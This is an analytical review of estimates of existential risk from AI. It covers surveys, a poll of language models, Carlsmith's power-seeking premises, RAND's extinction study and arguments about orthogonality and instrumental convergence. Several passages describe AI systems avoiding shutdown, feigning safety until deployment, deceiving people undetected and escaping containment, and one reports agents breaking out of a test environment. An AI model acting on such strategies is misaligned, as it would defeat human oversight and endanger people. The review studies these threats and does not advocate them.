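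However, critics object that all those versions named extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing of the question inflated the danger. There is some evidence that people rarely raise extinction themselves. Portfolio mentions a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. Both results can be true, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something already happening, so a high median doesn't measure how much researchers worry.

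More recent surveys of researchers are smaller and ask vaguer questions. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had contributed to AI papers. Playtech, a Romanian technology site, reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. "Plausible" and "major risk" have no agreed meaning, so nobody will be able to check the five-year answers in 2031.

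Almost 40% of those researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half favoured "slowing or stopping" it. If both figures come from the same survey, the difference would be the researchers who wanted development to stop altogether, and someone who read only one of the two reports would get a different idea of the majority view depending on which one it was.

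### When 241 language models agree

Unlike the groups described so far, which disagree with one another and among themselves, language models largely agree, at least on this question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question word for word to 241 models from 33 developers on 6 November 2026. Each model gave a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. Kauk asked each model everything five times at every reasoning level it offered.

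The models' median estimate was 10%, and 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the AI researchers who answered the question in 2023, that range was 0 to 70%. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers, and deliberate misuse hardly ever was. Most of the researchers Cybernews questioned thought the major risks came from how people would use AI and from its effects on society, though they weren't asked specifically about extinction.

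If 241 physicists had measured a quantity separately and got nearly the same result, that would be strong evidence. It would be strong because their mistakes would differ and mostly cancel out. The benefit shrinks when people make the same mistakes. If every pair of estimates has errors with a correlation of ρ, then the average of N estimates is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

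N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 241 models, the formula gives about 10 independent estimates at a correlation of 0.1, two at 0.5, and barely more than one at 0.9.

The correlation between the models' errors is unknown but probably high. Developers train their models on much the same human writing, which includes surveys and famous people's estimates, and they adjust the models' behaviour in similar ways. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. We can't infer the size of the shared error from the narrow range of answers, because an error that raised every answer by the same amount wouldn't change the range.

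If the true probability were 1% but people had written the same books, articles and survey reports, the models would probably still have produced estimates of about 10%. Their agreement is therefore about as likely whether the true probability is 1% or 10%, and it should hardly change anyone's estimate. Kauk reaches a similar conclusion and warns that the models may give users the impression of a consensus that humans don't have.

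Two results don't quite fit the idea that models just repeat an average. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest. Models that reasoned longer gave nearly the same best guess but a higher worst case. Capable models' estimates may reflect some information about their own abilities. But they might equally reflect better recall of the pessimistic literature, and models have been unreliable at assessing themselves in other tests. The answers were also fairly unstable. When Kauk compared single runs, only about half of the variation reflected lasting differences between models or settings, and the rest came from repeating the same question.

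Kauk suggests testing whether models give the same answer when developers leave published estimates out of their training data, and whether their answers vary with their measured abilities. If a model trained that way still produced an estimate of 10%, it couldn't have copied the number. People would still need an explanation of how the model reached it, and would have to check that explanation step by step, as they would a human expert's.

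## Risk analyses that break the outcome into steps

When a forecaster splits an outcome into steps, other people can accept some steps, reject others, and sometimes test one on its own. Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known attempt to do this for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely AI systems are to take power from humans permanently by 2070, a date many of his readers should live to see.

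### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These AI systems beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. They needn't be superintelligent, since they could be worse than humans at many other things. Carlsmith worries that they would seek power because power helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

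Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole chain:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
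| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. People could survive such an event, so his 5% is mainly a probability of disempowerment, and extinction by this route could be much less likely.

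The estimate is 80% rather than higher partly because planning agents might turn out to be less useful than they seem, with collections of specialised tools doing the work instead. Companies have put many AI agents to work since 2021, so this doubt now looks weaker.

On the third premise, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard, with present methods, to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances, because developers select for good behaviour without directly controlling the goals behind it. But systems only need to behave well in the circumstances they actually meet, and he is much less sure how hard that is to achieve. Training against visible misbehaviour may help a lot. A system might pretend to be safer than it is, but only if being deployed would serve its goals, and developers will be watching for such deception.

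A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Societies recover from disasters on that scale, so the fifth premise requires far more harm than the fourth. An AI system seeking power would need computing resources, money and probably human help, and it would struggle to hide laboratories or factories. After a frightening incident, people might recall products, pass laws or agree on international bans. Carlsmith also sees several ways these responses could fail. AI could improve too quickly for people to learn from small failures. Safer systems might cost more and lose out to riskier ones. A system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until misbehaving became worth the risk.

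Carlsmith asks readers to put very little weight on his exact numbers. When he entered low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Disagreement doesn't have to be extreme to produce that range, since six steps of 46% multiply to about 1% and six steps of 86% multiply to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The note he added to the report gives only the new total, but small changes to the premises could account for the increase. Raising each of the first five probabilities by a seventh, to about 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46%, roughly doubles the result.

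### The step on which superforecasters disagree most

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that they gave the whole argument a 1% probability. They gave 25% to the trillion-dollar failures, 5% to those failures growing into permanent disempowerment, and 40% to disempowerment being an existential catastrophe.

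If we substitute these numbers into Carlsmith's chain one at a time, the 25% lowers his result from 5.1% to 2.0%, the 40% lowers it to 2.2%, and the 5% lowers it to 0.6%. The disagreement that matters most is therefore about whether people could contain AI systems that had already done enormous damage. The disagreement over the last premise is partly about values, because someone who thinks AI rulers might create a good future can expect disempowerment and still deny that it would be a catastrophe.

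The superforecasters' estimates for the individual premises imply a lower risk than their overall estimate. Even if the first three premises were certain, the other three would multiply to 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.5%, which is half the overall estimate. This can happen because a group's typical answers to separate questions don't have to multiply to its typical answer about all of them at once. Still, anyone who quotes the superforecasters has to choose between two numbers that differ by at least a factor of two.

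They also gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200, so they expect some of the danger to come after Carlsmith's deadline. Carlsmith moved his own estimates somewhat towards theirs.

### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the other side and ask how humanity could come through the next few thousand years. They describe four routes:

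- In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard, and nobody ever builds an AI system powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- In a cultural plateau, people could build such systems but ban the research that leads to them.
- With alignment, powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- With oversight, some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

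Cappelen and colleagues compare the four routes to survival with slices of Swiss cheese, an image from accident prevention. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up. Likewise, humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail. They use "destroyed" to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives.

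If t, c, a and o are the probabilities that the four routes succeed, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is:

(1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o)

Someone who gives each of the four routes to survival a 50% chance gets a 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, chance of destruction. Another person might consider alignment the most likely route and give the four routes chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which makes the chance of destruction 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. If every route has a 90% chance, the chance of destruction is one in 10,000. If every route has a 10% chance, it is 66%.

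Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist in this last comparison thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. In fact, the pessimist thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99% and the pessimist puts it at 34%, so the optimist thinks survival is only about three times as likely.

The calculation is meant to show how confident an optimist must be. If you give the two plateaus a combined 80% chance, you still need a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works to keep the risk of destruction to 5%. Cappelen and colleagues see serious obstacles on every route. AI is attracting a great deal of money and talent, and even without superintelligence, millions of human-level AI systems could be dangerous. A ban would require competing countries and companies to agree. Powerful systems might come into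 conflict with humans over scarce resources, or because humans plan to control them.

Cappelen and colleagues argue against oversight on the grounds that human supervisors and shutdown switches sometimes fail, and that small risks add up over thousands of years. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one fatal failure in 3,000 years is about 95%. But if the risk started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the total chance would never exceed about 18%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that new abilities will repeatedly exceed what the safety methods of the day can handle, so dangerous periods will keep recurring. That may be right, but it is a forecast about thousands of years of technology, and it is of little use for estimating the risk in this century.

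### What the default is

Carlsmith's argument and the survival stories both multiply the chances of several things that must all go wrong, although the survival stories are framed the opposite way. The main difference is that Cappelen and colleagues ask a sceptic to explain how humanity will survive instead of finding flaws in a story of doom. They also use fewer steps, which can raise the estimate by itself. Someone who gives every step a 50% chance gets 6.25% from four steps but only 1.6% from six.

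The result changes far more if the steps are things that must go right. Suppose six steps each have a 50% chance. If doom requires all six, its chance is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If survival requires all six, the chance of doom is more than 98%. Someone who knows nothing about the steps can reach either conclusion, depending on which outcome they treat as the default.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) argues that most possible outcomes are ruin. To avoid it, he argues, people need a strategy for deploying AGI that keeps anyone else from destroying the world with it, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and organisations whose internal workings let them use that solution well. Failure in any one of these is enough for ruin. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, before counting deliberate misuse, and warns against assuming that humanity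 will handle AGI competently.

If the argument rested only on those three conditions, he would have to give each one less than about a 46% chance, on average, for the chance of survival to be below 10%. Those probabilities aren't absurdly low for tasks that nobody has done before.

A reviewer of Carlsmith's report made a related complaint. Carlsmith asks whether humanity gets to 2070 without a catastrophe, when the better question may be whether it reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. People could be unharmed in 2070 and still be in as much danger as before.

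Soares's arrangement lists the requirements for one plan to succeed, but humanity might survive without meeting them. Research might stall, governments might ban it, or systems might prove safe enough in practice without anyone having solved alignment in general. Ruin is also the default only if AI systems that nobody has carefully steered would tend to seek power and get it, which Carlsmith's middle premises put in doubt. Pessimists can also lower the estimated chance of survival by adding requirements, as sceptics can do for doom by adding premises.

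Carlsmith discusses two ways that splitting his argument into premises could understate the risk. People may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so each additional one lowers the result, a problem Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. For that reason, Carlsmith treats his product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. As a check, he restated the argument in three premises with chances of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admits that this check is weak, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version. He also points out that giving a single estimate for the whole claim can obscure how many separate things have to happen.

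The real structure is probably mixed, with several routes to survival that each need several things to go right. If the same six even-odds steps form two independent routes of three steps each, each route has a 12.5% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.875², or 23%. The probability of survival is thus 1.6% if all six steps must succeed, 23% if either route is enough, and 98.4% if any single step is enough. Analysts need to argue for their arrangement of the steps at least as carefully as for their numbers.

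### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People find it hard to imagine that they have. If alignment had failed, for example, people would have learned that controlling AI is harder than they hoped, and they should expect oversight to be harder too.

An example using the survival stories shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is easy, each of the four routes fails with a probability of 10%, and if it is hard, each fails with a probability of 90%. Considered separately, every route has a 50% chance of failing, and someone who multiplied those numbers would get 6.25%. The true chance that all four fail is:

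½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%

The first failure makes it much more likely that control is hard, so the later failures have probabilities of about 82%, 89% and 90%. Assigning 50% to each of them would underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

Dependence between steps can lower the estimated risk as well as raise it. In an argument like Soares's, where survival requires every step to succeed, dependence raises the estimate of survival, because organisations competent enough to solve alignment would probably also be better at using the solution. In the extreme case, where six even-odds steps all succeed or fail together, the chance of completing all six is 50%, whether they lead to catastrophe or survival.

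Work on one route can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city, and a safety measure that stops it. Because there is no accident, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a more powerful system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. An accident in 2030 might have led to a ban that saved everyone. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing an accident also prevents the harm it would do, but they suggest preparing to make political use of accidents and near misses.

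### Averaging over uncertain numbers

A health economist entered an essay contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrived. In his entry, he tried to account for uncertainty about each step. He surveyed 42 people from online communities concerned with AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the respondents' typical answers gave an 18.7% risk. He then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the answers, so it might combine one person's view of alignment with another's of containment. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used this method in 2018 to study why astronomers have found no other civilisations.

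About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about one in 20 gave a risk of 50% or more. The distribution is lopsided because one low answer can pull the whole product down, and no high answer can make up for it. If four steps have chances of 60% and a fifth has a chance of 10%, the product is about 1.3%, and even a sixth step that is certain can't raise it. To summarise the 5,000 results, the economist converted each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds, and converted it back to a probability. That gave his headline estimate of 1.6%. (It matches the result for six coin flips only by coincidence.)

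The simple average of the same results was far higher, at around 15%, and for most purposes it is the better guide. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes you draw a ball from. Each box holds a thousand balls, with one red ball in the first and 200 in the second. The chance of drawing a red ball is the average of 0.1% and 20%, or about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%, and anyone who offered bets on red at those odds would lose money on average. The simple average is also the right figure for someone unsure whether the risk from AI is tiny or large.

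The geometric mean can be a reasonable way to combine real people's forecasts of the same event, but many of the 5,000 simulated forecasters hold combinations of views that no respondent held. Someone who thinks alignment is hard probably also thinks a misaligned system would be hard to contain, and random mixing removes that connection. The economist acknowledged that his method is very sensitive to this problem. He also tried merging some of the steps, which reduced the share of very low results but hardly changed the 1.6%.

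His more useful finding is that two questions best separated his low-risk simulations from his high-risk ones: whether an AI system that seeks power could go on to disempower humanity, and whether someone would deliberately set an AI to end humanity. The first question also divided his respondents. Those who called themselves experts gave people about a one in four chance of correcting such a system, while the others gave roughly even odds. The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith most about the same step, although they answered different questions in a different year.

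### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In a 2025 study called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on national security, examined the last step. They asked whether an AI could kill every human with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, or geoengineering (the deliberate alteration of the climate), not how likely AI systems are to gain power. For each method, they considered what extinction would require and what would stand in the way. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, explains that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

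They found extinction possible but very difficult to bring about. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises the comparison by saying that nuclear war and climate change are unlikely to end the species and that pandemics are a bigger threat. People are numerous, widely scattered and adaptable. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would still leave about 830,000 alive, over 160 times the extinction threshold of 5,000 used in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

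In a passage quoted by The Sociable, the researchers concluded that none of the three dangers would plausibly cause human extinction unless someone or something intended it. Even a determined actor would face significant constraints. The researchers said an AI would need to aim for extinction, control important physical systems, be able to enlist or deceive people without being found out, and be able to keep itself running after humans were gone.

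These conditions give people something to watch for, but the study could not rule out extinction. The researchers allow that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill everyone. They examined only dangers that people already understand, and they did not estimate how likely an AI is to meet the four conditions. Online readers disagreed about how reassuring the study was. One found its conclusion about nuclear winter "hardly comforting", and another replied that the researchers had deliberately considered only extinction and weren't trying to offer comfort about nuclear war.

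The study is more relevant to Hubinger's and Hinton's claims than to Carlsmith's, because AI systems could disempower people without killing them. Carlsmith notes that a system might gain most of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services. Many of the obstacles RAND describes apply to an AI that has to act in secret in a world run by humans. A system that already controlled industry and armies would have less need to hide or persuade anyone, so extinction could be very unlikely as a first move and much more likely after a takeover. That would depend on the system's goals, which RAND assumed rather than tried to predict.

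### Loss of control without a number

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It cites the RAND study but gives no probability for loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The report notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. It examines which abilities a system would need to escape control, whether the system would tend to use them that way, and what tests of existing systems have found. It judged that systems at the time showed early signs of such abilities, but not enough for a loss of control.

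The report appeared in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face. A reader can use that event to update the part of the assessment that deals with evading restraints, without deciding how much to change a figure such as 10%. But without a number, a government can't compare the risk to that of a pandemic or a nuclear war, and people who think a loss of control is nearly impossible can endorse the same text as people who expect it.

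### What to measure

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turns Carlsmith's premises into claims that researchers can investigate separately. Experiments on present systems can provide evidence on whether AI systems know that they are AI systems and can tell training from use, whether capable systems develop goals that conflict with human ones, and whether systems with such goals seek power. These experiments can't show whether future systems will behave the same way. The last premises are harder to test because nobody can run an experiment on the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

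Analysts can use such a chain to compare safety measures without knowing the total probability. Halving the probability of any one step halves the product, whether it started at 1% or 40%. On this calculation, halving the chance that people release a dangerous system reduces the risk as much as halving the chance that they fail to contain it, so the cheaper measure is the better choice. The comparison holds only if the measures don't affect the other steps or other routes to disaster. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives an example where it wouldn't hold. Restricting the most advanced models to governments and trusted parties might prevent some disasters, but it could make a dangerous concentration of power more likely.

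Containment looks like the best step to study first. Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ on it by a factor of eight, more than on any other premise compared here, and the economist's survey picked out the same step. Researchers can study parts of it now by measuring how quickly people notice that a system has escaped a test, how long it can keep running on outside computers while they try to shut it down, and whether copies of it survive.

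## Predicting a system more intelligent than its predictors

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought that nobody could foresee what would happen after machines surpassed human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called that moment a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He had already met the problem in his fiction. He once tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account of the rejection in its entry *Vingean uncertainty*.

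Taken literally, Vinge's claim would rule out every prediction about superintelligence, including the reassuring ones. It wouldn't make extinction likely, because not knowing what a system will do isn't evidence that it will kill anyone. But Vinge didn't take it literally. He named human extinction as one possibility and expected superhuman minds to merge, copy parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows.

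Vinge also predicted that people would fail to keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would feel like about 32 seconds to the masters. Vinge had little doubt that over some years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He could predict the escape without knowing what the advice would be, because he assumed that the prisoner would want to get out.

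This prisoner differs from other humans only in speed. Vinge was less sure what to expect from what he called strong superhumanity, a mind that differs from ours in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

### Knowing who will win without knowing how

In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he can't predict the moves that former world chess champion Garry Kasparov would make against an ordinary grandmaster. He can still predict that Kasparov will win, because he knows Kasparov is trying to win and believes he is good at it. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may be confident of arriving without knowing any of the turns.

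You cannot reliably predict the moves of a player who is better than you. Arbital explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. If you could always tell where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself.

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same chances. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably has a strength you missed, whereas one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Knowing Deep Blue's skill and goal therefore helps you predict the result of the game, even when it doesn't help you predict the next move.

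Chess organisations put numbers on such forecasts with the Elo system, which rates players by their past results. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A rating gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91 per game. That player might win 91% of the games and lose the rest, or win 82% and draw 18%.

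*The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) checked the ratings against 1.54 million games played between 2007 and 2010. In the 836 games where the rating gap was exactly 400 points, the favourites scored 88.2%, slightly less than the formula gives. With a gap of 700 to 900 points, they typically scored between 98% and 100%. So a person who can't follow a grandmaster's thinking can still predict very reliably that the grandmaster will beat a beginner.

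Skill alone doesn't make these forecasts reliable, however. The rules of chess define winning and the legal moves, and both sides start with equal forces. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a good amateur. A new superintelligence might start with a much smaller or much larger disadvantage than that, since people would own the computers it ran on but it might be able to copy itself. Chess ratings are also based on thousands of earlier games, and there is no such record of contests between humans and a superintelligence.

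Extra intelligence also helps more in some contests than in others. Any careful adult can draw every game of noughts and crosses, so even a superintelligence could not beat one. AI Impacts notes that no amount of intelligence allows reliable long-range prediction of chaotic systems, where a tiny error in the starting measurements soon makes a forecast useless. Extra intelligence probably helps less in wars and politics than in chess, but more than in predicting the weather, though nobody has measured how much.

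The most serious gap is in predicting the system's goal. A superintelligence that would win any conflict with humans is dangerous only if it has a reason to enter one. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) suggests three ways to predict what such a system would pursue. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If they make it by copying a human brain, it may inherit human motives. If we know nothing about its final goals, we may still be able to work out which intermediate steps would serve nearly any final goal.

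### Whether intelligence brings good values

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that a search for the best plan can serve any purpose, so a machine could be superb at planning and care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. If he is right, we can't assume that a superintelligence would be wise in the ordinary sense, which includes being kind, though many people expect it to be.

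Bostrom has several answers to the objection that a very intelligent being would discover what is morally good and be moved by that knowledge to act. The objection fails if the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. Even if Hume was wrong, a machine's moral beliefs might motivate it but be outweighed by a stronger desire. A machine might also be brilliant at planning without ever forming moral beliefs, or it might have nothing that corresponds to beliefs and desires at all.

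Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

These arguments show that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal, with minor exceptions that Bostrom grants, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal. They don't show that bad goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend this modest claim but then rely on a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is fair, because knowing that a pack of cards could be in almost any order doesn't tell you what order it will be in after someone sorts it.

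*General purpose intelligence* (2013) defends a narrower, more practical thesis about what people could build. It argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly. The thesis doesn't establish which goals an AI will have, because that depends on how people train it.

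*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes one version of the rival view, which holds that a superintelligence should be kinder than humans because humans became less violent and more inclusive as their cultures advanced. The paper answers that the orthogonality thesis shows otherwise, but an unkind superintelligence could be possible and still be rare. A better answer is that the trend comes from a single species whose members share social instincts and benefit from trading with one another. Nobody knows whether it would continue in a mind that lacks those instincts and has little to gain from trade.

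*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI will come to agree on values. It concedes that what those truths are and how anyone discovers them remain open questions. This matters for survival because some people, mentioned in *AI Risk Skepticism*, think it would be good if more advanced beings replaced humanity. If they were right, a superintelligence with perfect moral knowledge would be a threat to us.

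Müller and Cannon object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the usual argument for extinction risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that humans will lose control requires *general* intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis requires only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. A generally intelligent system might examine its own goals and decide against killing everyone.

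The mathematician Olle Häggström asks in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) why the AI would care about what it had decided was right. For it to care, objective moral truths would have to exist, moral statements would have to be capable of being true, and grasping a moral truth would have to motivate whoever grasped it. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström doubts that the right combination holds, though he admits that part of his case is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have stable final goals, which is itself in dispute. Even if Müller and Cannon's objection is right, a system with only instrumental intelligence might still be able to take control, if planning, persuasion and engineering are enough to do so.

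Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, considers the systems companies build rather than all possible minds. Language models learn from human writing, which mixes knowledge with values, so a model that picks a plausible continuation usually picks a morally acceptable one. If someone asks a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it may propose new materials, but Heylighen says it will never propose human flesh. This argument resembles Bostrom's prediction by inheritance, with human writing in place of a human brain.

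It is a good reason not to treat an AI system's goals as a random draw from everything possible. But Heylighen puts the chance of that suggestion at zero, which leaves no room for his account to be wrong. Human writing also includes murder plots, frauds and coups. Companies now train models further by rewarding them for completing tasks, and Heylighen himself warns that strong pressure to maximise one measure leads a system to exploit loopholes. Researchers can measure how much of the inherited decency survives that training, at least in present systems.

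### Means that serve almost any goal

The other way to predict a system's behaviour without knowing its goal is instrumental convergence, the idea behind Carlsmith's premises about power-seeking. Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent achieve almost any goal: continuing to exist, keeping its goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, having better technology and having more resources. Even a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recount the paperclips, if it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to do so.

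Some versions of instrumental convergence are not pessimistic. For example, the scientist James Lovelock predicted that intelligent machines would want to keep the Earth cool because they would need to, whatever else they wanted.

Bostrom allows that some agents might not find expansion worthwhile, such as those that face equally powerful rivals or lack efficient ways to turn raw materials into something useful. Someone who knows that a superintelligence would seek resources still doesn't know how it would try to get them.

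Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people run together three claims of very different strength. He illustrates the difference with money:

| Claim about power | The same claim about money |
|---|---|
| It would help agents with many different goals | Nearly everyone could use more of it |
| Many agents will pursue it | Most people work for pay |
| Many agents will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Few people rob banks, and fewer still try to rule the world |

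Only the last claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and the first doesn't establish it. Thorstad could use the money from a bank robbery, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system would have to care so little about such things that it would accept humanity's disempowerment in order to gain power.

The distinction is sound, but Thorstad's last claim is stronger than a pessimist needs. A catastrophe requires only one agent that seeks total power and succeeds, not a wide range of agents that seek it. Suppose 1% of capable systems would try, and companies deploy 200 of them. If the systems are independent, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. They wouldn't be fully independent, since companies train them in similar ways, and other AI systems might help stop the one that tried. Still, showing that most systems would be decent doesn't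 show that people are safe.

Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence for a different reason. A model writing a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible answers, more than any computer could ever evaluate. Similarly, no agent could list everything that might obstruct a paperclip factory, such as termites or sunspots. He concludes that a machine devoted to a single goal could never work out how to remove every obstacle, including humans.

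No machine can find a perfect plan, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov without examining every possible game of chess, and people build companies and win wars without listing all the obstacles. Heylighen's stronger argument is that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns where reliable information is scarce, which would limit how far a superintelligence could outplan humans in the real world.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

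Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and tries to maximize its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. They define power roughly as the ability to reach valuable states in the future.

In a small example of the result, an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different values can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best state is one of the three that require staying on. If we know nothing about the agent's goal and treat every assignment as equally likely, there is a 75% chance that it does better by avoiding shutdown. With 99 states open to it instead of three, the chance is 99%.

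Turner and colleagues proved more generally that when one choice leaves open copies of everything another choice offers, and more, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as the second. The theorem describes the best policy for each set of rewards, not how companies train real systems or what goals the training produces.

According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some means are useful for a very wide range of goals but doesn't think power-seeking is one of them. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish the catastrophic version of the claim. In the example above, the agent harms nobody by staying on, so we can't infer from the calculation whether it would stay on if that meant disempowering everyone.

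In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized the argument that AI systems will probably scheme against people because so many possible goals would lead them to. They pointed out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should never work, because far more networks fit their training examples and fail on new ones than fit the examples and succeed. Yet trained networks regularly succeed. Training doesn't select a network at random, so counting the possible networks doesn't show which kind training will produce.

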